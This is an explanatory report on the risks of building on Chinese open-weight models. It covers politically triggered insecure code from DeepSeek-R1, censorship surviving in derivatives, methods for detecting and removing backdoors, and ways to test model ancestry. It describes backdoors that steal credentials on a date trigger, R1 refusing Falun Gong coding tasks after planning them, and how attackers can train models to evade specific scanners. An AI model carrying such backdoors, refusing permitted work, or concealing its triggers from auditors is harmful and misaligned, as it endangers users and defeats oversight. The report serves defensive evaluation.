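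The finding that most resembles a backdoor comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. Researchers gave 50 programming tasks, in areas such as databases and cryptography, to the full DeepSeek-R1. They also specified whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, although this had no bearing on the task.

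They tried 121 versions of this description, including a blank one, and ran each with every task five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the code for security. A person also graded 85 of the answers, and judged against those grades, the automated grader was right 91% of the time about which code was vulnerable.

When the prompt didn't describe what the code was for, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

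The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description had 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time for any one description. CrowdStrike compared 120 descriptions with the blank one, so a few should differ that much by chance, and it doesn't say whether it allowed for this. But such gaps would be unlikely to fall by chance on the groups and places that Beijing is most sensitive about.

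In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group, with user accounts and an administrator's page. R1 built one that worked, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Every site it built in repeated runs had severe flaws, and 35% of the sites stored passwords insecurely. Sites it built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. It sometimes planned the whole program in its visible reasoning and then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals had to come from the weights.

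CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, an unintended effect in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on others. Political training may have taught R1 to associate these groups with bad things, and that association may have affected the code it writes. Another possible explanation is that any irrelevant detail can distract a model, but this doesn't explain why political terms had the clearest effect.

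The pattern would also be a poor method of sabotage. A saboteur would want a reliable flaw and a trigger that nobody would guess, but R1's code became somewhat worse after words that any suspicious tester would try first. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese rules, which goes well beyond CrowdStrike's evidence. Insecure code exposes a Uyghur charity's website to intruders whether or not DeepSeek intended it, but intent matters to an official deciding whether the company attacked its users or merely trained a model badly.

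### What derivatives inherit

The best evidence on retrained Chinese weights comes from Japan, where Ito and Takaguchi counted 19 models that six companies had built from Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. Developers typically continued pretraining the base model on Japanese text, as in case C but on a smaller scale, and often fine-tuned it afterwards.

Ito and Takaguchi tested four of these derivatives, all based on Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. They asked each model 300 questions in Chinese about overthrowing the government, national security and separatism. The questions came from a set that a Chinese standards body published with Fudan University. They used a computer to search the answers for phrases that signal a refusal or a hedge.

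| Models | Number tested | Refused or hedged | Average out of 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 122 |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 35 |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 17 |

The derivatives hedged or refused far less often than the Chinese models but about twice as often as Llama. Ito and Takaguchi conclude that some derivatives kept traces of Chinese censorship. The table can't show how much censorship the Japanese training removed, because the Chinese average includes Baichuan, DeepSeek and other families that the derivatives don't descend from. The method also misses censorship when a model gives the official line without hedging or refusing. But the test was in Chinese, and Kimi's scores suggest that Japanese users might see less censorship in Japanese.

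Perplexity made R1 1776 to remove the censorship from DeepSeek's R1, and reported success based on its own tests. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues examined a smaller version, which Perplexity had made from a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Their program wrote the opening words of the model's reply, which led it to reveal topics it would avoid. At normal precision, the model showed little sign of censorship, but refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions returned in a quantised (lower-precision) copy.

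A likely explanation is that Perplexity's training had suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it, and that rounding the weights weakened that suppression. Companies often quantise a model just before deployment to save memory, so a company that tests only the full-precision version hasn't tested the model it ships.

Censorship can also disappear when a developer trains another model on a Chinese model's answers instead of copying its weights. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds distilled models for customers. CTGT trained a student model for financial work on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It then compared the student with DeepSeek on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about China and a similar one about something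 else. Models from four American companies judged the answers.

When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model replied that there was no evidence they existed. The student replied that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT had expected the student to pick up some censorship through subliminal learning, but found that it didn't. Earlier work on subliminal learning gave little reason to expect this transfer unless the student started from the same weights as its teacher.

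CTGT studied only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CrowdStrike found the opposite in a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. The insecure-code pattern carried over almost unchanged and was often stronger. The training material may explain the difference. A student model trained mostly on bond-price calculations has few political evasions to copy, whereas DeepSeek was trying to reproduce R1's general abilities. This is only a guess, since the two studies also measured different behaviours.

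CTGT's experiment is relevant to case D, where the developer uses a foreign model's outputs. It offers little reassurance about cases A, B and C, where the developers keep the foreign weights. The Japanese models are the better comparison for those three cases, and they had lost much of the censorship but apparently not all of it.

### What the US government has alleged

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' joint advisory (2026), the developers took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with Beijing's knowledge, and used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' restrictions.

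For each company, the agencies list the models it used and the skills it copied, but they include no request logs or account records that an outsider could check. Some of the dates also can't be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek took material from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The errors are more likely due to careless drafting than invention, but they make it harder to take the rest on trust, as readers must for much of the case.

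The accusation is about theft of American work, and buyers shouldn't read it as evidence of sabotage.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect someone of distilling their models, so that the copies turn out worse. If a Chinese developer trains on the altered answers and releases the weights, an American company could download a model with the resulting faults and have no way of knowing that they came from an American developer's defensive measure.

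In Finding 5 of their November report, the House committees claim more broadly that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to Bot Mutiny, the committees cite independent research on models writing insecure code when prompts contain political terms, which sounds like CrowdStrike's research. They also cite assessments of the newest Zhipu model's hacking ability, and point to how cheaply someone can strip its safeguards.

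This evidence supports the claim that behaviour can vary in unexpected ways. A company that tested R1 only on ordinary programming tasks would have missed the effect of mentioning Tibet. But the evidence doesn't show that anyone planted a trigger, and neither does the committees' example from South Korea. Several banks and other financial firms there suffered break-ins in September and October, and the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner say the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Since the model was in the attacker's tool, the banks would have been just as exposed if they had never installed a Chinese model.

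The committees also received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex. Officials may therefore know something the public doesn't, but private buyers can't use that evidence in their decisions.

Chinese officials and state media reject the accusations. When the White House made a similar charge about distillation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. A week before the agencies' advisory, the state-run *Global Times* attacked Western security research more generally. In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences says that publishing "risk reports" on Chinese models is a typical way to scare companies away from them without formally banning them.

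The article has some support for its claim about motives. It quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who wrote in July that agencies could issue informal guidance to spread "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). It also cites an Axios report that officials had discussed publicising potential backdoors instead of imposing a ban. But a tester's motive doesn't make a measurement wrong. Anyone can download R1 and repeat CrowdStrike's prompts, and CAISI's favourable hijacking results for GLM-5.2 are hard to reconcile with a campaign to make every Chinese model look bad.

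### What the lack of a known backdoor proves

Officials have worried that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors that send out users' information. Albergotti wrote in July 2026 that no solid evidence had ever established this, and neither the agencies' accusations of copying nor the evidence reported for Finding 5 establishes it either. How much this should reassure a buyer depends on how likely it is that someone would have found a backdoor if one existed.

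Suppose a buyer starts with a probability p that a model contains a backdoor. Let d be the chance that, if it did, somebody would have found it and said so by now. After hearing of no discovery, the buyer should lower the probability to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This example uses an invented starting probability of 10%. For a crude backdoor that common prompts would trigger, d might be 90%, which lowers the probability to about 1%. For one that needs a secret string of characters, d might be only 10%, which lowers it only to about 9%.

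The public record is therefore fairly good evidence against crude sabotage. Developers have made well over a hundred thousand derivatives of Qwen alone, and someone would have noticed a model that often sent passwords to a server in Hangzhou. The US government would also have had good reason to announce such a discovery, though an intelligence agency might keep quiet to protect its methods. The record is weak evidence against a backdoor meant for one target, because most users would never type the trigger, and if one did by accident, the result might look like an ordinary mistake.

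Chinese developers also have reasons not to risk planting a backdoor. A proven backdoor in Qwen would damage Alibaba's business around the world, and Alibaba couldn't destroy the evidence, because thousands of people have copies of the weights. Researchers could examine those copies years later with better methods. The risk of exposure might deter a company acting on its own more than one under government orders.

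The same reasoning applies to American models, whose makers haven't proved them clean either. A buyer may reasonably start with a lower p for a developer that American courts can reach. With d close to zero, the buyer's conclusion depends almost entirely on that starting guess, and two buyers who disagree about Beijing's intentions will still disagree no matter how many months pass without a discovery.

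## Can testing show that a base model is clean?

A buyer that has the model's weights can look for a backdoor itself by prompting the model, searching for likely triggers, or recording the model's internal calculations. Researchers using these methods have reported detection rates of around 90% or higher, but mostly on small models with simple planted backdoors.

### Testing behaviour

The most direct test is to run many prompts and look for bad answers. If n prompts produce none, the buyer can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than about 3/n of similar prompts. For 30,000 prompts, that is one in 10,000. But if the attacker's trigger isn't in the test prompts, the result is no evidence about how the model will respond to it. Random guessing is very unlikely to find even a five-token trigger, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3×10²³ sequences of that length.

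A tester can improve the odds by varying details an attacker might use as a trigger, such as the date, the customer's name or the language. CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1's less secure code this way. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a planted backdoor that made an agent send out credentials only when the system date was in 2026. The agent still did its normal work, so a benchmark that checked only task completion could miss the theft even with the date set to 2026. To catch it, the tester would also have to log every command.

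Testing can find a backdoor only if the tester guesses the condition that triggers it and recognises the harm. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by several words in different parts of a prompt, and others triggered by a topic or writing style.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that searches for triggers without being told what they look like. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

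1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Some of these outputs repeat poisoned training examples.
2. It finds strings that recur in the outputs and breaks them into candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate before ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the candidate largely separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
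4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when given a trigger. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 13.

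The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. An attacker could prevent some of this by training the model to ignore partial or similar triggers.

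The tester still needs some idea of what harm to look for. In the last step, Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed phrases and a code-security tool for insecure code. Detecting biased financial advice would need another measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends it as one defence among several.

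Detection rates can also fall when other researchers test a method on their own backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two earlier detectors did worse on their models than in the original papers. Another group later looked for memorised poison in its own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it. The scanner might have similar trouble with a foreign base model. The models used to test it were backdoored through fine-tuning, but a first developer could plant a backdoor during pretraining and then train on trillions of clean tokens.

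*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary. All fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares the results with those for a few clean fine-tunes and picks the token that stands out most as the candidate trigger.

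This identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with roughly 360 million weights each. With a correction for differences in training settings, a related test flagged none of six clean models. But an importer may have nothing trustworthy to subtract. It could check a stranger's fine-tune of Qwen against Qwen itself. To check Qwen, it would need an earlier version, which would also come from Alibaba.

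Khilar also showed that an attacker could defeat the method by penalising the telltale pattern while planting the backdoor. The method then failed on every model tested. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were just as accurate on clean prompts.

### Reading internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model calculates while processing a prompt. They can differ between a triggered prompt and an ordinary one before the model writes anything. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported a simple way to detect this difference in the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

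The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes". They recorded the activations for both at a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other. If v is the resulting list of numbers and a(x) is the list of activations for a new prompt x, the probe's score is

s(x) = v · a(x)

A high probe score meant that the model was about to misbehave. When a random prompt that would set off the planted behaviour was compared with a random prompt that wouldn't, the first scored higher more than 99% of the time. Building the probe required no knowledge of the trigger. In a clean model, the same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

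However, the researchers needed triggered prompts to learn that the probe worked. A buyer without such prompts would see only the scores for ordinary ones and couldn't tell whether any prompt would score higher. The probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in service than for approving it beforehand.

The signal was also suspiciously strong, since the best of 1,000 random lists of numbers scored 95.3% on the same measure. Anthropic warned that the signal might be a side effect of how it had inserted the backdoors.

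Newer work tries to find suspicious prompts without knowing the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. A backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning for the same reason, because that training data is also unlikely to contain the trigger. They then run the suspect and the copy on a wide range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

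In all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the real trigger stood far outside the normal range, and related prompts often did too. In one model, which quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of prompts. An auditor could have worked out the trigger from that ranking, though the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method is much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it.

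The method ranks prompts instead of classifying the model as clean or not, so it has no simple false-alarm rate. Some prompts will rank highest even in a clean model, and a person must decide whether they indicate a problem.

Haselhorst and colleagues also used the method to look for political censorship in two Chinese models with about 7 billion weights each. Prompts about sensitive Chinese topics stood out moderately in Qwen2.5 but barely in DeepSeek, where no relevant group reached the top ten. An auditor who didn't already know about DeepSeek's censorship would probably have missed it. The method hasn't been tested on mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2.5, or on any model close to its size.

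An attacker who tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from this method had to weaken it. Haselhorst and colleagues treat this as encouraging, but one weakened version would still suit an attacker well. It fired 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st, by which point many auditors would have stopped reading.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked for the activations that carry the trigger in models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features. When the trigger was known, these features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers from the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more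 realistic settings.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

Detection rates can mislead a buyer when compromised models are rare. Suppose one base model in 1,000 is compromised, and a scanner catches 90% of compromised models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. All three numbers are assumptions. The 90% is close to Microsoft's result, but 13 clean models are too few to establish the 2% rate.

Out of 100,000 models, 100 would be compromised. The scanner would flag 90 of those and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. A flagged model would therefore have only about a 4% chance of being compromised. Among the models that passed, 10 would be compromised and 97,902 clean, so a pass would lower the chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

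Those figures assume that the attacker hasn't prepared for the scanner. An attacker who knows how it works can run it privately, change the training, and release only a version that passes. Suppose the scanner now flags only 10% of compromised models, but still flags clean models at the same rate as before.

| Out of 100,000 models | Unprepared attackers | Attackers who know the scanner |
|---|---|---|
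| Compromised models flagged | 90 | 10 |
| Clean models flagged | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| Chance that a flagged model is compromised | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a passed model is compromised | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 1,100 |

A pass would then be almost no evidence that the model is clean, and a flag would be much weaker evidence than before. Khilar's experiment suggests this is realistic for at least one method. Keeping a scanner secret would help, but then outside researchers couldn't check its error rates.

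When a scanner flags a model, staff should test it further instead of rejecting it automatically. Microsoft's scanner makes this easier because it supplies a candidate trigger, which staff can try in hundreds of prompts. If the model repeatedly produces the same harmful command, it has a working backdoor, but odd answers to an odd string may be a false alarm.

If a buyer started with a 10% probability that the model is not clean, instead of one in 1,000, the same error rates would put that probability at about 83% after a flag and about 1% after a pass. Companies build on only a few major base models, so nobody can estimate the starting probability by counting past cases.

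### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find. They studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. A bank might use one to approve or reject loan applications. With a secret key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer.

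Let h be a model from honest training and h′ one from the attacker's version of that training. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|Pr[T flags h] − Pr[T flags h′]|

is too small to be useful. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. If such a test wrongly flagged 2% of clean models, it would flag almost exactly 2% of backdoored ones, and neither a flag nor a pass would tell the buyer anything.

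Goldwasser and colleagues proved different results for testers with different levels of access. If a tester can only send inputs and see answers, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoor activates only when small details of the input form a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. They also showed that such a backdoor can survive gradient descent, the training method used in fine-tuning. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature-checking part is easy to find in the weights. The result is therefore more worrying for customers who rent a closed model, American or foreign, than for those who download one.

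For a tester with the complete weights and training data, the proofs cover only two narrow types of model. The first uses random Fourier features, which apply fixed random calculations to the input, and trains only what follows. Its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The second is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights, and its proof assumes that a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to detect. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and changes only its random numbers, so even an accurate record of the data and program wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

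These proofs don't show that practical backdoors in language models are undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proofs depend on knowing the random distribution of a clean model's weights. A pretrained model's weights have no such known distribution, and a hidden change must also survive calculations in many later layers. In addition, the theorem shows only that an attacker can build an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors it was tested on.

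Researchers have since extended the theory, but not to ordinary language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks with many layers, but the first layer must be random and frozen, and the others must meet strict mathematical conditions. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is very different from making an agent steal passwords. The backdoors that Eggen and colleagues planted in modern image classifiers resisted several defences, but the researchers have only conjectured, not proved, that these backdoors are undetectable.

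*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models. It assumes that honest developers also scramble their finished models with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is still far too inefficient for practical use. A buyer would have good reason to question a model scrambled this way.

A theoretical result also favours the defender when an attacker plants a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggered or normal. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the attacker's training run is then itself a way to learn the trigger rule. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples could repeat the run and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

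Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's model followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both were right about half the time, no better than chance.

The result gives an importer limited reassurance because the defender needs examples that activate the backdoor, and finding them is usually the hardest part of detection. It also doesn't cover a developer who writes a backdoor directly into the weights, as a foreign base developer could. Theory therefore does not settle whether such a developer could hide a backdoor in a modern language model from every practical test.

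### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer could treat every imported model as compromised and clean it without first checking for a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this can work even for undetectable backdoors, but only when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern.

Their example is a program that adds and subtracts correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 7 + 5, a user picks a random number, say 20, asks the program for 7 + 20 and 5 − 20, and then asks it to add the results, 27 and −15. Each attempt involves three calculations, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with different random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong when asked directly. Nobody knows how to break up a request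 in a similar way when the task is writing software.

For language models, developers rely on special training, which has no such guarantee. In targeted latent adversarial training, the developer finds small changes to the activations that make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave well despite them. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but must have some idea of the misbehaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, while ordinary safety fine-tuning did not.

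*BackFlush* (2026) reports stronger figures. Its method, which doesn't require knowing the trigger, cut the success rate of planted backdoors from 95–99% to below 1%. The triggers included typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns. The treated models had a perplexity of about 6, meaning they were roughly as uncertain about the next token as if choosing among six equally likely ones. The researchers considered the models' usefulness preserved, but perplexity is a poor measure of what a business might lose, because a model can predict ordinary text well and still have become worse at fixing software or following long instructions.

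Buyers should therefore compare the treated model with the original on their own tasks. They also can't confirm that the treatment removed an unknown backdoor, because they don't know which trigger to test. They could plant a harmless backdoor in a spare copy and check that the treatment removes it, but a skilled developer's backdoor might be harder to remove. The treatment makes most sense where a hidden fault would do more harm than a small loss of performance.

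## Testing whether one model descends from another

No available test can rule out a hidden backdoor, so a cautious buyer will still want to know which base model a product came from. Sellers don't always disclose this. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a model's parent, but the entry is optional and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent.

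Researchers try to determine whether one model descends from another by comparing their fingerprints, which are measurements of a model's weights or outputs. Comparing weights usually gives stronger evidence but requires both models' files. Comparing outputs can work even when a model's weights are not public, as with Composer 2.5. Both methods require a candidate parent, so neither would find a match for a model built on a base that nobody outside its developer has seen.

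### How a test of independence works

The middle layers of a language model contain thousands of small units that each calculate one number. Their order doesn't matter, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The random starting weights determine which kind of unit ends up in which position. Two developers who train separately therefore have no reason to expect similar units in matching positions, even if they use the same text. A fine-tuned model does have units that match its base's, because fine-tuning adjusts each unit without moving it.

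*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this fact. The test starts by assuming that the two models began from separate random weights. This is the null hypothesis, which the evidence may lead the tester to reject. The test statistic is a score that should be unusually high only if the assumption is wrong. To calculate it, Zhu and colleagues pair up the most similar units in the two models and measure how well the positions of the paired units agree.

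The p-value is the probability of a score at least that high if the null hypothesis is true. One way to calculate it is to shuffle one model's units many times and score each shuffled copy. If k of T shuffled copies score at least as high as the real model, then

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A standard formula gives the p-value for the position-based score directly, so it can be far smaller.

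A small p-value justifies rejecting the assumption that the two models had separate starts. But a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that descent is 99% likely, because that probability also depends on how plausible descent was before the test. The p-value also doesn't show which model came first, whether both descend from a third, or whether anyone broke a licence. Answering those questions requires release dates and company records.

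A tester who compares a model with many possible parents also needs a stricter threshold. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool holds fingerprints of 37 base models. If a tester compared an unrelated model with all 37 and counted any p-value below 0.05 as a match, the chance of at least one false match would be about 85%, assuming the comparisons were independent.

### How accurate weight comparisons are

Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. These models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the tests identified all 69. The p-values for related pairs were typically too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. To check for false alarms, they also trained two models on the same data from different random initial weights and found no sign that the two were related.

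The exact version of the test works only if both models have the same design and nobody has disguised the weights. A more robust version needs neither condition, but its p-values are no longer guaranteed to be valid. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its scores were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. It could also trace parts of a model, such as the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had cut down to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

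In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) suggest why these traces last. Many different arrangements of the weights produce identical outputs, and a model's random starting weights determine which arrangement it has. Training changes weights only to improve the outputs, so it is unlikely to move them from one equivalent arrangement to another. Their method checks whether two models share an arrangement, starting with the numbers that represent each token. It classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a public benchmark where four earlier methods scored between 81% and 99.6%.

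Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool for routine use. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes on a laptop. They compared 15 published models with eight possible bases. The tool found the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the eight and made no false matches in the other 107 comparisons.

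That record is encouraging, but zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make. When the estimated probability of descent is between 50% and 90%, their tool reports only that the evidence is suggestive.

A developer can try to hide a model's ancestry by disguising its weights, and researchers have defeated several fingerprints that others had thought robust. Using several unrelated measurements makes hiding ancestry harder. If one shows a strong match and another shows none, the disagreement is a reason to look more closely.

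### What outputs can reveal

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only the ability to send prompts. The tester gives the suspect model and its possible parent up to a few thousand short random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect with unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, the tester concludes that the suspect descends from that parent.

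Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, it identified 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. Using more prompts identified more of the derived models but made positive results less reliable, because the method began to pick up slight similarities that had other causes. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four, drawn at random from a varied collection of models, fewer than 10% of positive results were correct.

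The null hypothesis here is that the suspect resembles the possible parent no more than it resembles the controls. This is weaker than the null hypothesis in a weight test. A small p-value shows that the resemblance is unusually strong, but similar training data can also make two models resemble each other.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this problem. Two research models from the Pythia family, trained separately on nearly the same text, agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while a real fine-tune of one of them agreed with its base on only 77.1%. Nikolić and colleagues' method gave the unrelated pair a p-value of about 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar problem with another measure of outputs, which placed Llama 2 closer to some unrelated models than to its descendant CodeLlama.

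Kuditipudi and colleagues test for descent using the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle their text before training, and a model predicts passages it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early. A fine-tuned model inherits this pattern from its base model. A model from a separate training run would show the same pattern only by chance, even if its developer used the same text, because the text would have been shuffled differently. The tester therefore checks whether the suspect model better predicts passages that came later in the original model's training.

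The researchers tried this test on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. They estimated that testing a small commercial model would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices.

However, the tester needs the first developer's training data in its original order. Moonshot could in principle use the method to check whether a hosted product descends from Kimi, for instance to enforce its licence, but an American official would need Moonshot's help. A developer could disclose only part of the order, such as when the model saw each Wikipedia article, but a Chinese company has little reason to help American officials enforce a ban on its models.

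### Qwen's traces in NVIDIA's Nemotron models

Some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models descend from Qwen, some from Llama, and some from weights that NVIDIA trained itself. NVIDIA has documented each model's origin, so Chang and colleagues at Cisco and VAIL could check their tools against known answers.

Cisco's tool compares models' weights, and its catalogue held 184 models. VAIL's tool runs a fixed input through each model and measures how the model turns it into scores for the next token. Its catalogue held 1,159 models. For each Nemotron model, the researchers took the nearest neighbours (the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 most similar in VAIL's) and calculated what share were Qwen models.

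| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Average Qwen share, by weights (range) | Average Qwen share, by outputs (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

A group's enrichment is its average share of Qwen neighbours divided by Qwen's share of the catalogue. An enrichment of 1 means the group has the share of Qwen neighbours that the catalogue's make-up would predict. For the models built on Qwen, enrichment was 1.74 by weights (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02) and 1.89 by outputs (1.53 to 2.24), with both intervals well above 1.

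The result was less clear when all the Nemotron models were grouped together, because many of them have no Qwen weights. Enrichment was 1.46 (interval 1.15 to 1.76) when measured by outputs and 1.27 (interval 0.99 to 1.56) when measured by weights. The second interval just includes 1, which would mean no enrichment.

Both tools put the three groups in the expected order, with the Qwen-based models first and the Llama-based ones last. To test whether chance could explain this, Chang and colleagues randomly reassigned the models to groups 100,000 times. The reported p-values imply that no reassignment produced an ordering this strong in Cisco's data, and only one did in VAIL's.

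The models with NVIDIA's own weights had about as many Qwen neighbours as expected when compared by weights, but more than expected when compared by outputs. One explanation Chang and colleagues consider is that NVIDIA used Qwen models to write some of its training data, but they can't rule out differences between the two catalogues as the cause.

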